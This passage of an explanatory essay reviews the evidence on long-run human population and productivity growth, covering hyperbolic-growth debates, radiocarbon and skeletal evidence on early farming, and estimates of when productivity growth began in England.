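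Garfinkel also asked what the figures would imply if they were right. He fitted the growth equation to population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and got a scale exponent B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth (B = 0) and excludes Kremer's hyperbola (B = 1). As he added later data, B became clearly positive only once he included data up to about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made B positive earlier, but this result disappeared when he dropped a single interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

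Kremer's estimate of B is close to 1 because his data include the industrial era. Garfinkel points out that a single jump in growth can also produce a positive B. If a population didn't grow at all before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterwards, it would have grown faster when it was larger, so the regression would find B above zero even though growth changed only once. A one-off transition, in which something removed a barrier to growth, therefore fits the record at least as well as a long acceleration.

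He leans towards such a transition, partly because of what historians report. Most of the key industrial inventions came from Britain, while China had about 30 times as many people but made little technical progress at the time. In the twentieth century, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for long periods, so bad institutions can hold back growth whatever the population size. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that a larger population may also try out more of them. This reconciles the theory with these cases but makes it harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

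Other kinds of evidence might replace the guesses, but each has problems. Geneticists can estimate an "effective" population size from the variety in people's genes. A commenter on Garfinkel's work argued that this is a poor guide to head counts, because if one tribe wipes out another and takes its land, total numbers can rise while genetic variety collapses. The same doubt applies to the genetic estimate at the start of Hanson's series.

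Garfinkel trusts archaeological series somewhat more, especially those that use radiocarbon dates. Many of them show a sudden rise followed by a plateau or a decline, which fits a smooth hyperbola poorly. He read this off published graphs and gave about a one-in-three chance that the series can't help decide whether growth was hyperbolic. Alex Lintz, who worked with him, then analysed such data in a master's thesis and found a few jumps, long stagnation and no clear link between population and growth until the last few hundred years. Lintz warned that he had rushed much of the work.

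### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in his reply to Garfinkel that the population figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too poor to use. But he thinks that discarding them removes evidence for both sides. The figures suggest faster growth than in the preceding 10,000 years, which supports acceleration, but slower growth than a smooth acceleration would predict. Without them, there is still an obvious speed-up over the longest spans of time and another after 1500, where the data are better.

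Christiano argues that a model with three exponential eras fits this later period badly, even though its extra parameters should help. He also questions why anyone would start from separate eras. People believe in the two revolutions because of the same kind of historical storytelling that Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures.

Garfinkel answered that the years after 1500 can't settle the matter. A transition that took a few centuries would also look like steady acceleration while it lasted. Potatoes and maize from the Americas grew on land too poor for wheat or rice, giving Europe and China a boost that may never recur. The figures for 1500 to 1800 are also still guesses for most of the world. As late as the 1970s, he recalled, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%.

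This answer allows a transition to last for centuries, follow any path and have several causes. Almost any data would fit such a transition, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Christiano concludes only that growth has sometimes accelerated and might do so again. Garfinkel partly agrees, noting that if growth has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation gives better than even odds of at least one more jump.

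Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B, since any B above zero leads to a singularity. When population rises a hundredfold, its growth rate rises a hundredfold if B is 1 but only tenfold if B is 0.5, and the milder trend is easy to miss in bad data. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero is the more important question. His own range for B, from −0.2 to 0.5, rules out Kremer's value but still allows considerable acceleration.

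Measurement error also tends to push this estimate down. If the population figure for some date is too low, the growth rate calculated from that date to the next will be too high, so the regression makes small populations look faster-growing than they were. Garfinkel's failure to find a clearly positive B before 1750 is what one would expect if growth was steady, but also if it was accelerating mildly and the figures were poor.

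Roodman also found "roughly proportional" too vague to test, for the same reason he gave against Hanson's model. But the data are so bad that he doubted better statistics would help much.

### Yakovenko's two curves

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted the record again using a newer version of HYDE for the years before 1800. He added an ordinary exponential term to the hyperbolic equation:

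dN/dt = (N/T)·(1 + N/N_B).

N is population, T is a time constant and N_B is a population size at which the growth pattern changes. When N is much smaller than N_B, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential at a rate of 1/T, but when N is much larger, growth is hyperbolic. The equation follows from assuming that knowledge sets the population growth rate and grows in proportion to both existing knowledge and the number of people.

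For the years up to about 1700, Yakovenko finds T = 2,800 years and N_B = 390 million. (The abstract gives T as 2,080 years, but only 2,800 agrees with his other numbers.) After that the population grows much faster than this curve, so he fits a second one, with T = 593 years and N_B = 443 million. The two curves cross in 1693.

In this equation, B is no longer constant. A 1% larger population raises the growth rate by N/(N + N_B) percent, which gives the last column below.

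| Year | People, on the curve | Growth per year | B at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 23 million | 0.04% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 190 million | 0.05% | 0.33 |
| 1191 | 390 million | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1693, first curve | 580 million | 0.09% | 0.6 |
| 1693, second curve | 580 million | 0.39% | 0.57 |

Growth is almost exponential until about 3000 BCE and then accelerates gently for more than 4,000 years. In 1693 the growth rate more than quadruples without any change in population. Continuous acceleration therefore describes the record before and after 1693, but not the jump itself. The earlier curve would reach infinity in 3130 if it continued, and the later one does so in 2030.

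The near-exponential start depends on which population guesses are used. Yakovenko's curve has 23 million people in 5000 BCE and 49 million in 3000 BCE, while Kremer's table has 5 million and 14 million. In Kremer's figures, growth was very slow until 5000 BCE and then rose sharply. One estimate from 1986, which De Long mentions as an exception, puts the population around 5000 BCE at about 40 million, eight times the usual figure. If the population went from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 40 million in 5000 BCE and 170 million in the year 1, growth averaged 0.046% a year before 5000 BCE and 0.029% afterwards. Growth would then have slowed after 5000 BCE, when Kremer's figures show it speeding up.

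The break around 1700 rests on better evidence, but its exact date, 1693, is the point where two fitted curves meet, and Yakovenko gives no margin of error. He attributes the break to the mass use of fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But more people burn more fuel, so the two would rise together even if fuel hadn't caused the break. Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little to the world economy until the nineteenth century, which is too late to explain the break.

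#### A population peak in 2030

Yakovenko then replaces the infinity in 2030 with a peak. Close to that date, his formula is approximately

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²).

Far from 2030, the 32 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is a hyperbola much like von Foerster's. Near 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion. The curve is symmetrical, so population would fall back to 5.8 billion, the curve's value for 1998, by 2062.

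The formula peaks in 2030 regardless of birth rates, because Yakovenko took that year from the old hyperbola and chose a function that starts to decline then. He allows that the peak could come a decade or two later. In an extended version of his equations, the population eventually settles at 443 million, fewer than he finds in 1700.

The forecast already looks wrong. The world's population was about 8.3 billion in November 2026, slightly above the predicted maximum. The curve implies growth of about 0.5% between 2024 and 2025, but the population grew by 0.9%. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fitted a model to the recent period, in which growth has slowed as population has risen, and projected 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. Yakovenko's description of the past doesn't depend on the peak, but the forecast's apparent failure is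 another reason not to extend a curve just because it has fitted well for three centuries.

### Which accounts survive

Population growth cannot have been constant throughout human history, even if the early figures are badly wrong. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Even if they had started from a single couple, reaching 4 million people by 10,000 BCE would have required average growth of only 0.008% a year. Kremer's figures imply average growth of about 0.037% a year over the next 10,000 years, and the rate would still be 0.024% if his starting figure were half the true one and his figure for the year 1 were twice the true one. Growth must also have been far below today's rate for most of history, because at 1% a year two people would have 170 million descendants in less than 1,900 years.

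Population and output figures before 1500 don't show whether growth rose gradually or in jumps. A strict hyperbola from 10,000 BCE to 1960 is hard to reconcile with Garfinkel's range for B or with Yakovenko's need for a second curve. A weaker acceleration, with B between 0 and about 0.5 and large random shocks, remains possible. Cold Takes calls the fit between past data and accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous, which is a fair description of this weaker version.

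Hanson could also be right that growth came in separate eras, but the figures can't confirm that the growth rate was constant within the farming era. His curves fit De Long's estimates more closely than a hyperbola does, but the difference is small compared with the likely errors in those estimates, so it is little reason to prefer his model.

Population figures are less informative about Philippon's equal steps, which concern total factor productivity (TFP), but they do rule out steps that have stayed the same size since 10,000 BCE. If technology had improved by the same absolute amount every year over that period, its percentage growth would have fallen as its level rose, and in a Malthusian economy population growth would have fallen with it. On Kremer's assumptions, technology improved about sixfold by 1800, so population growth should have slowed to a sixth of its initial rate, but it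 rose. Equal steps can therefore describe the long run only if the step size increased at least once, and the early figures are too rough to show when or how often it did.

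## Whether farming made human numbers grow faster

Most world population figures for the early farming period are guesses, so they can't show whether farming made human numbers grow faster. Archaeologists have better evidence in skeletons and dated remains from ancient cemeteries and settlements, but they disagree about what it means.

### A change that took thousands of years

People ate wild cereals long before anyone farmed them. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020), people in the Levant, along the eastern Mediterranean, began to live in long-term settlements and harvest wild grain around 20,000 years ago. About 14,000 years ago, people at Jeftelik in western Syria cut wild cereals with sickles, but this was a minor part of their plant gathering, according to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*.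 *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the later shift to domesticated crops as a series of small steps, each giving people slightly more control over their food.

Farming began independently in many regions, but *Spread of the cycles* notes that some farming peoples later went back to foraging. Farming also spread slowly. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) dates its advance from the Near East across Europe to between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago. In Hanson's model, farming doesn't dominate the world economy until about 4900 BCE, some 5,000 years after the first farmers.

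Because of this delay, even a large effect of farming would at first have been hard to see in the world total. If farmers made up 5% of humanity and their numbers grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, world growth would have risen by only 0.005 percentage points. World growth could have changed very gradually even if growth in each village changed suddenly.

### More births, then more deaths

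In many parts of the world, cemeteries from after the start of farming contain a larger share of children and teenagers than earlier ones. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, a French researcher who studied ancient populations, took this as a sign that more children were being born, rather than that more were dying. When birth rates are high, each generation is larger than the one before, so young people make up a larger share of the living and therefore of the dead. Researchers usually leave out children under five, whose skeletons are often missing, and calculate what share of the rest died between the ages of 5 and 19.

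Bocquet-Appel (2011), in *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions*, reports an abrupt rise in fertility in data from 200 cemeteries. In *When the world's population took off*, he estimates the rise at two births per woman and calls the change the Neolithic demographic transition. Settled life and a diet rich in cereals probably made the rise possible. According to Wells and Stock, the main change was shorter gaps between births rather than fewer deaths.

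Such a large increase in births can't have kept populations growing for long. Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović (2016), in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, describe two stages in Bocquet-Appel's theory. At first, the population grows by 1 to 2% a year. Then deaths catch up with births, especially among infants, because people in permanent villages get new diseases, live close to their own waste, breastfeed for less time, eat a less varied diet and work harder. After that, births and deaths rise more or less together, and growth stays only slightly above zero.

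The cemeteries are therefore good evidence that births rose but poor evidence about long-run growth, which depends on the small difference between births and deaths.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists estimate long-run population growth from summed radiocarbon dates. A larger population leaves behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, which archaeologists can date by measuring how much of their carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, has decayed. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time, so each measurement gives a range of possible calendar years, some more probable than others. Adding these probabilities together for thousands of samples produces a curve that is higher in periods with more dated remains. The curve can show relative changes, such as a doubling of the population, but not how many people there were.

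Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared this method with the cemetery evidence. They collected 8,023 dates from 24 regions of central and north-western Europe, and skeletons from 101 cemeteries. Farming reached some of these regions about 7,500 years ago and others, such as Britain, about 6,000 years ago, so they counted years from its arrival in each region. To keep heavily studied sites from dominating, they weighted each period of occupation at a site equally, however many dates it had.

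The typical share of young skeletons rose from 16% among foragers to 27% among farmers. The curve of dates followed the curve of young skeletons with a correlation of 0.855, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Downey and colleagues had smoothed both curves heavily, and any two smooth curves that rise at about the same time will have a high correlation. The match also supports the rise in population better than the later fall, because the fall in the curve of young skeletons is within its margin of error.

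In the radiocarbon data, the population grew by 0.172% a year for 420 years after farming arrived, enough to double it. It then shrank for about 840 years and lost a fifth of its people. Growth over the whole 1,260 years averaged only about 0.04% a year.

*Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* attributes the boom to migration. On this interpretation, a region's population rose when farmers arrived and fell when many of them moved on to the next region, while the total population of farmers grew steadily.

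The choice of which sites to date can also create a false boom. Porčić and colleagues used 72 dates from 21 early farming sites in Serbia and found two peaks, around 6000 and 5650 BCE, before a steep fall. They suspect the first peak may exist only because archaeologists want to know when farming began and so prefer to date the oldest sites.

### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly tested the effect of farming by using 7,900 radiocarbon dates to estimate how fast a hunter-gatherer population grew in what are now the US states of Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, that population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years and ending up about 18 times as large. Early European farming populations grew at the same rate, within the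 margins of error.

Zahid and colleagues had to correct for lost material. Old remains have had more time to rot or wash away, so even a population of constant size would seem to grow. They used a formula that other researchers had derived from volcanic deposits, in which the expected number of surviving remains is proportional to

(t + 2,176)^(−1.39),

where t is their age in years. Dividing the curve of dates by this expression removes the effect of the losses. According to the formula, remains from 13,000 years ago should be 42% as common as remains from 6,000 years ago if the population was the same size. Such losses alone would look like growth of 0.012% a year. Without the correction, the estimate for Wyoming and Colorado rises from 0.041% to 0.053%, so the result doesn't depend much on it.

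The population grew unevenly. About half the time, it differed from the long-run trend by a factor of more than 1.25, and over a century or so it could rise or fall more than ten times as fast as the trend.

Zahid and colleagues also cite radiocarbon estimates of population growth of 0.05% a year for North America as a whole and similar growth in Australia, where people also lived by foraging. They calculate from the HYDE database that world population grew by 0.043% a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago. They treat this as an independent check, but HYDE's early figures seem to come largely from the same guesses as Kremer's, so the agreement is weak support.

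#### How a few extra births double the growth rate

Growth this slow requires births and deaths to be almost equal. As an approximation, the growth rate is

r = ln(R)/T,

where T is the length of a generation and R is the average number of a woman's daughters who themselves go on to have children. If a generation is 25 years, growth of 0.04% a year means that R is 1.01, so 100 mothers in one generation are followed by 101 in the next. For growth of 0.08%, the next generation needs 102.

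Zahid and colleagues applied a fuller version of this equation to the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers. They found that the population would grow by 0.04% a year if women averaged 4.11 births each, and twice as fast if they averaged 4.15. Nobody knows the death rates of prehistoric foragers, so 4.11 may be far from the true figure, but the growth rate would be just as sensitive to small changes in the number of births.

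The two extra births in Bocquet-Appel's estimate are fifty times the difference between 4.11 and 4.15 births per woman. If women went from 4.11 to 6.11 births and death rates didn't change, growth would jump to about 1.6% a year. The share of girls who lived long enough to have children would have to fall by a third to bring growth back to 0.04%. The cemetery data and the radiocarbon data can therefore both be right, since more deaths could have offset the extra births and left the long-run growth rate unchanged.

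Populations on several continents grew at nearly the same rate. This is surprising, because the same arithmetic implies that tiny differences in births or deaths should have made their growth rates diverge. Zahid and colleagues conclude that something common to all humans limited growth, either their biology or the global climate. The climate had become warmer and more stable by about 12,000 years ago. If the end of the ice age made human numbers grow faster, farming has received the credit because it began at about the same time.

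#### Problems with the comparison

Zahid and colleagues measured growth over the part of the record in which the population was clearly growing. The curve for Wyoming and Colorado flattens and then falls between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, and including those years would lower the average growth rate. They suggest that growth slowed or people moved away, and they note that the data for North America as a whole don't show this decline.

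Steady growth may also be unusual for foragers. *Environment versus Technology* describes population growth in western North America as a "hockey stick", with most of it coming very late. The upturn began around 500 CE, when the bow and arrow appeared, and doesn't match the climate record. If this account is right, foragers' numbers also depended on their technology, and a constant growth rate set by climate or biology can't fully explain them.

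The size of settlements is a more serious problem. A radiocarbon date from a farming village normally counts the same as one from a foragers' camp, although Downey and colleagues estimate that farming settlements had two to eight times as many people. Suppose the true ratio is four and a record covers 4,000 years, with foragers at the start and farmers at the end. Ignoring the difference would then lower the measured growth rate by about 0.035 percentage points a year, almost as much as the entire rate that Zahid and colleagues found. The radiocarbon curves could therefore leave out much of the increase that farming brought when people first adopted it.

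### What the radiocarbon growth rate measures

Anthropologists who have counted living foragers find much faster growth than 0.04% a year. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen 2020) lists annual rates of 0.26% among the !Kung, 1.6% among the Hadza and 2% among the Ache. At 1 to 3% a year, 100 foragers would become billions in less than 2,000 years. Since this never happened, forager populations must also have crashed at times.

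Historical records show such crashes among the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, who were still mainly hunter-gatherers when tax collectors began counting their adult men in the sixteenth century. Their numbers grew by 1 to 3% a year in good periods and then collapsed. One crash, between 1577 and 1590, came during a war between Russia and Sweden. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people at the time complained of hunger and a lack of game.

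Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates could reveal population booms and crashes that recur every 50 to 100 years. They simulated a foraging population with such cycles, drew 5,000 simulated dates from it, and processed them like real ones. The booms and crashes disappeared from the resulting curve, which showed little more than the long-run average population. That average depended on how much food the environment produced. When the average stayed constant, the curve showed almost no growth, even though the simulated population kept rising and falling.

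They conclude that radiocarbon growth rates are not directly related to births and deaths, and that using them to calculate births per woman may give meaningless results. They still think the method captures real long-term changes. They interpret the 0.041% for Wyoming and Colorado as the growth rate of the number of people the region could support. In a Malthusian economy, better technology increases this number, so it is the right one for studying long-run growth. But a better climate also increases it, and the dates alone don't show which was responsible.

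#### A higher level or faster growth

Farming could have caused a one-time increase in the human population, or it could have made the population grow faster from then on.

Take a region that supports 10,000 foragers but could support 100,000 farmers. If its people take up farming and the population grows by 1% a year, it reaches the new limit after 230 years and then stops growing. Measured over 5,000 years, growth averages 0.046% a year, even though the population was constant for more than 90% of that time.

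Suppose that farming has a lasting effect on growth, so that the number of people a region can support grows by 0.08% a year with farming and 0.04% without it. Over 5,000 years, foragers become 7 times as numerous and farmers 55 times. After another 5,000 years, the figures are 55 and about 3,000. The ratio of farmers to foragers keeps increasing, whereas a one-off rise in the number a region can support would leave it constant.

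These two effects are easy to confuse in the world total. If twenty regions like the first one take up farming one after another, 250 years apart, their combined population rises from 200,000 to 2 million over 5,000 years. No region grows for more than 230 years, although farming seems to have started a long era of growth if only the total is visible. Each new region adds the same 90,000 people, so the total grows linearly. Its growth rate falls from 0.15% a year to less than 0.02%, and growth stops when no regions are left to convert.

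The actual world population kept growing after farming had spread. In Kremer's figures, it rose about 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. If the switch to farming accounts for a tenfold rise, later improvements must account for the remaining fourfold, or about 0.014% a year over the whole period. This is still several times faster than the 0.003% a year he gives for the previous 15,000 years, but both starting figures are guesses, and the warmer climate could explain part of the difference.

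### More food from the land, less for each hour of work

Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that farming made life easier. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, Bowles (2011) estimated how many calories people got from an hour's work. He used archaeological evidence and data on foragers and on farmers who worked with hand tools and had plenty of land. The Associated Press (2011) reported that farming produced about three fifths as much food per hour as foraging. At that ratio, a family that could find its food in five hours of foraging would need more than eight hours of farm work.

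Farmers got much more food from each hectare, which is why their numbers could rise. But this doesn't explain why anyone would choose to farm if it meant working longer for the same meal. *Spread of the cycles* suggests that growing some food becomes worthwhile above a certain population density. Where people are few, foraging takes less work than farming. As their numbers grow, foragers have to go further for scarcer food, while an extra farmer can clear another field.

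Downey and colleagues take the cemetery data as evidence against the idea that population pressure led people to farm, because European foragers' numbers were not rising much beforehand. But farming came to Europe from outside, so the data don't show what happened where it began. In an announcement by the Santa Fe Institute (2011), Bowles instead attributes farming's early success to social, military and demographic advantages. A group with more children could outnumber its neighbours even if its members were worse off.

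Skeletons also suggest a harder life. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles writes that the first farmers were smaller and sicker than foragers in many regions. He adds that this alone doesn't prove farming was less productive, because disease spreads more easily when people live close to each other and to their animals. Wells and Stock suggest that farmers' bodies used more energy for having children and fighting infections, leaving less for growth in height. This would explain how the population could grow while health got worse.

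The link between farming and poor health is clearer in some places than in others. Parkinson and colleagues estimated the height of 361 people who lived in the central Mediterranean over the last 30,000 years. Average height had been falling for thousands of years before farming arrived. It then fell faster and reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago, although the population had been shrinking since its peak around 7,500 years ago. In a simple Malthusian economy, people should have eaten better as their numbers fell, so the amount of land per person can't be the only reason they were short.

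If people could maintain their numbers at a lower standard of living, population is a less reliable measure of early technology. In Kremer's formula, with land's share at one third, the population would become 4.6 times as large without any improvement in technology if the income at which it is stable fell by two fifths. This is only an illustration, because food per hour of work isn't the same as income. But some of the increase in population after farming began may reflect lower living standards rather than better methods.

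### What an early start was worth

Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 can help to separate a one-off rise from a lasting one. In an earlier version of *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, they report that societies that began farming earlier or had better land had denser populations. Neither advantage made people noticeably richer, as Ashraf and Galor also found for technology in general.

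In the year 1, regions where farming had begun earlier were typically more densely populated than equally fertile regions where it had begun later. This suggests that farming populations kept finding ways to feed more people from the same land. If farming had raised population only once, two equally fertile regions where it began 9,000 and 6,000 years ago would each have filled up within a few centuries, and they would have been equally crowded long before the year 1. The evidence isn't conclusive, because regions where farming began early may have had other lasting advantages, such as better crops and animals.

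Kremer's comparison of regions also suggests that farming made populations grow faster. Around 1500, the Old World had almost 190 times as many people per square kilometre as Australia, where people still lived by foraging. If both began with similar densities in 10,000 BCE, the Old World's population grew faster by an average of 0.045 percentage points a year. With the highest modern estimate of Australia's population, 1.5 million, the difference is still 0.028 points. Australia has far more desert, and nobody knows how dense either population was at the start, but it is hard to believe that foraging and farming populations grew at the same rate for the whole 11,500 years. Equal growth is more plausible for the first few thousand years of farming, the period Zahid and colleagues examined.

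### Growth in waves

More recent work has moved away from treating the start of farming as a single event. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* finds that populations on several continents grew in waves lasting 365 years on average, among foragers as well as farmers. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports cycles lasting several centuries on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. In Europe, where the estimate uses more than 91,000 dates, growth was more closely related to how stable the climate was than to how warm or wet it was.

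Freeman, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations*, attribute the waves to innovation. A new way of producing food lets the population grow until the gains run out, and then another innovation starts the next wave. Over thousands of years, the resulting growth looks roughly exponential. Diets with more carbohydrates support more people but leave populations more exposed to large declines, because the damage people do to their resources takes time to show. Across 16 regions with good radiocarbon records, farmers and herders did suffer downturns more often than other groups. Populations that had been through more downturns lost fewer people in the next one and recovered better.

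Very small gains can produce the long-run growth in these records. If a wave came every 365 years and left the population 16% larger, growth would average 0.04% a year. Farming could speed up growth by making the gains larger or more frequent. *A model of long-term population growth* raises the possibility that the transition to farming was just one case of a more general process, in which foragers' innovations could also lead to bursts of growth.

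This is a problem for Hanson's growth modes. His hunting mode doubles every 224,000 years, or grows about 0.0003% a year, but foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew more than a hundred times as fast for 7,000 years. His farming mode grows 0.076% a year, while the long-run rate among early European farmers was closer to 0.04%. If these estimates are even roughly right, growth had already sped up among people who still hunted, and farmers took thousands of years to reach the rate in Hanson's model, so growth rates didn't simply jump when people changed from hunting to farming.

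The equal growth rates also fit poorly with Kremer's model. North America's foragers had few people to learn from and almost no contact with the Old World, so under his model they should have invented less and grown more slowly than Eurasians. A better climate could have hidden the difference for a while by raising growth on every continent. The model better fits the later period, when the Old World pulled far ahead.

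The evidence best fits a large increase in the number of people that land could support, which spread from region to region over thousands of years and was followed by further improvements. That increase alone would have sped up world population growth for a long time, but not permanently. Growth lasted because farmers kept improving their crops, tools and methods, but radiocarbon dates give little sign that they made improvements faster than foragers did during the first few thousand years of farming.

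## When modern productivity growth began

England's records are far better than any evidence on early farmers. Manorial officials recorded harvests and wages as early as the thirteenth century, yet researchers still disagree by more than 500 years about when the English economy began to grow. They disagree partly because some measure income per person, some wages and some total factor productivity (TFP), which need not move together in a Malthusian economy.

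### Dates from 1270 to 1800

The traditional date is around 1800, when factories and steam engines were spreading. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published estimates that made the Industrial Revolution look more gradual. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, calculated that industry grew about a third more slowly in the decades around 1800 than historians had thought. This implies that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as large as they had assumed. According to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, a British Academy lecture, Crafts put the growth of output per person at 0.31% a year from 1700 to 1760 and 0.35% from 1780 to 1801, so by these estimates growth was barely faster in the first decades of mechanised spinning.

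In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) went back much further, adding up the output of farms, industries and services. They found that income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. Their earlier working paper, *English Economic Growth*, gives an average growth rate of 0.20% a year. According to Broadberry (2024), in *The Size of the Medieval Economy*, much of this growth came in two bursts of about 40% each, one after the Black Death arrived in 1348 and the other in the second half of the seventeenth century. The population was falling both times, so the higher incomes alone don't show that technology improved.

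The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated England's output from wages, rents and returns on capital. *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209-2008* gives such high output and efficiency for medieval England that Clark calls the result a puzzle. In an updated version of his series, productivity in the mid-nineteenth century is no higher than in the fifteenth.

The two sides also dispute the farm figures. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark (2017) argues that farm output can't have grown fourfold between 1270 and 1870, as the estimates of Broadberry and colleagues require. One of his tests is whether the harvest of 1300 would have provided enough work for everyone. Broadberry objects that Clark's figure for medieval cropland exceeds the area English farmers ploughed in 1871 by over 4 million acres.

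#### How many days people worked

In many medieval decades, a day's wage bought about as much as it did in 1800. If income per person rose anyway, people probably worked more days. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared pay on annual and daily contracts and estimated that people worked about 100 days a year in 1360 and nearly 350 in 1850.

*Before the Dawn* (Clark and McComb, 2021) used the cost of food to test how many days a year people worked. Someone who works 100 days a year needs each day's pay to cover 3.65 days of food, so a day's food can't cost more than 27% of a day's wage. Employers sometimes fed their workers and paid them less in cash, and the difference shows what the food was worth. Between 1350 and 1602 it averaged 41% of the wage, almost the same as in 1834, when people worked at least 300 days. Skeletons also suggest that medieval people were as tall as those of 1800.

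The food test is good evidence against a 100-day work year if wages were a family's only income. But many labourers may have had a plot of land or some animals to live on when nobody hired them, and employers may have served better meals than workers ate at home.

Technology could have improved even if living standards didn't rise. England had about 4 million people in 1600 and 18 million in 1850, according to the Hoover Institution's *Comments on When Did Growth Begin?* (2023). Supporting over four times as many people equally well on the same land requires better methods, more capital or more imports.

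### Measuring productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, turned this reasoning into a measure of productivity. They assume that employers pay workers what the last worker hired adds to output. With land fixed, each additional worker adds less, so

wage = (1 − θ)·A·(land/workers)^θ.

A is total factor productivity, and θ determines how steeply wages fall as the number of workers rises. The simplest version of the model estimates productivity in three steps.

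1. They plot wages against population. From 1250 to 1300, the population grew and wages fell. Plagues then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The economy had moved up and down a single curve, which it could not have done if productivity had grown in the meantime.
2. They use the Black Death to find the slope of the curve. The plague reduced the population for reasons unrelated to wages or technology, so the change in wages shows the effect of having fewer workers. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. This gives θ = 0.70, so a population 1% smaller raises wages by about 0.7%.
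3. They treat any lasting change in wages that population doesn't explain as a change in productivity. With this slope, doubling the population should cut wages by 38%. If wages stay the same instead, productivity has risen by 62%.

Clark built his population series by assuming that productivity didn't change between 1520 and 1540. Using that series to estimate productivity would be circular, so for the years before 1540 Bouscasse and colleagues used only the trends in the village and manor records behind it.

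The table shows their estimates of productivity growth per decade. The last row gives the 95% range for the version they prefer.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Range for the previous row | −1% to 1% | 1% to 4% | 3% to 8% |

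In the preferred version, productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. At 2% a decade, productivity would take about 350 years to double, which is slow by modern standards. If people worked more days over time, as Humphries and Weisdorf estimate, the growth figures rise to 3% and 6%, because wages held up despite a larger increase in labour.

#### Why land came to matter less

The estimates for the nineteenth century differ so much because they depend on how one explains the rise in wages as England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Under the earlier relationship between population and wages, that growth should have made wages collapse. Since they rose, either productivity grew very fast or crowding no longer reduced wages as much.

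Bouscasse and colleagues think that crowding mattered less because of coal. Energy from horses, workers and firewood requires land for fodder, food and forests, but steam engines burning coal need very little land. Rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew enormously, which supports this explanation. In the model, the exponent on land falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860.

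This accounts for much of the gap between 16% and 5%, but it doesn't mean technology improved slowly. A steam engine that frees an economy from dependence on land is a better technology in the ordinary sense. If such improvements are to count as productivity growth, the higher figure is the right one to use.

The model also holds the importance of land constant until 1760. According to figures Bouscasse and colleagues cite, coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 50% in 1700 and 92% in 1850. If land had begun to matter less before 1760, part of the growth they find after 1600 also came from the switch to coal.

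Their account also explains why wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was rising, a puzzle economists call Engels' Pause. In the model, rapid population growth is enough to hold wages down, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for keeping the gains.

#### How firm the date of 1600 is

Bouscasse and colleagues point out in a footnote that Kremer's growth rate for 1200 to 1500 lies within the margin of error of the estimate of zero growth before 1600. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by 0.6% a decade. With θ at 0.70, this implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, which would add up to only 15% between 1250 and 1600. The English data are therefore compatible with both no growth and the slow early growth that the theory of continuous acceleration requires.

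The date is uncertain too. In the simplest version, the probability that growth picked up before 1640 is 60%, and the probability that it did so before 1680 is 73%. The second break, in 1810, is an assumption. In slides from November 2022, Bouscasse and colleagues put it around 1760 and found growth of 3% a decade before it and 4% after. That version also allowed for changes in days worked, but the estimated size of the industrial speed-up depends on choices like these.

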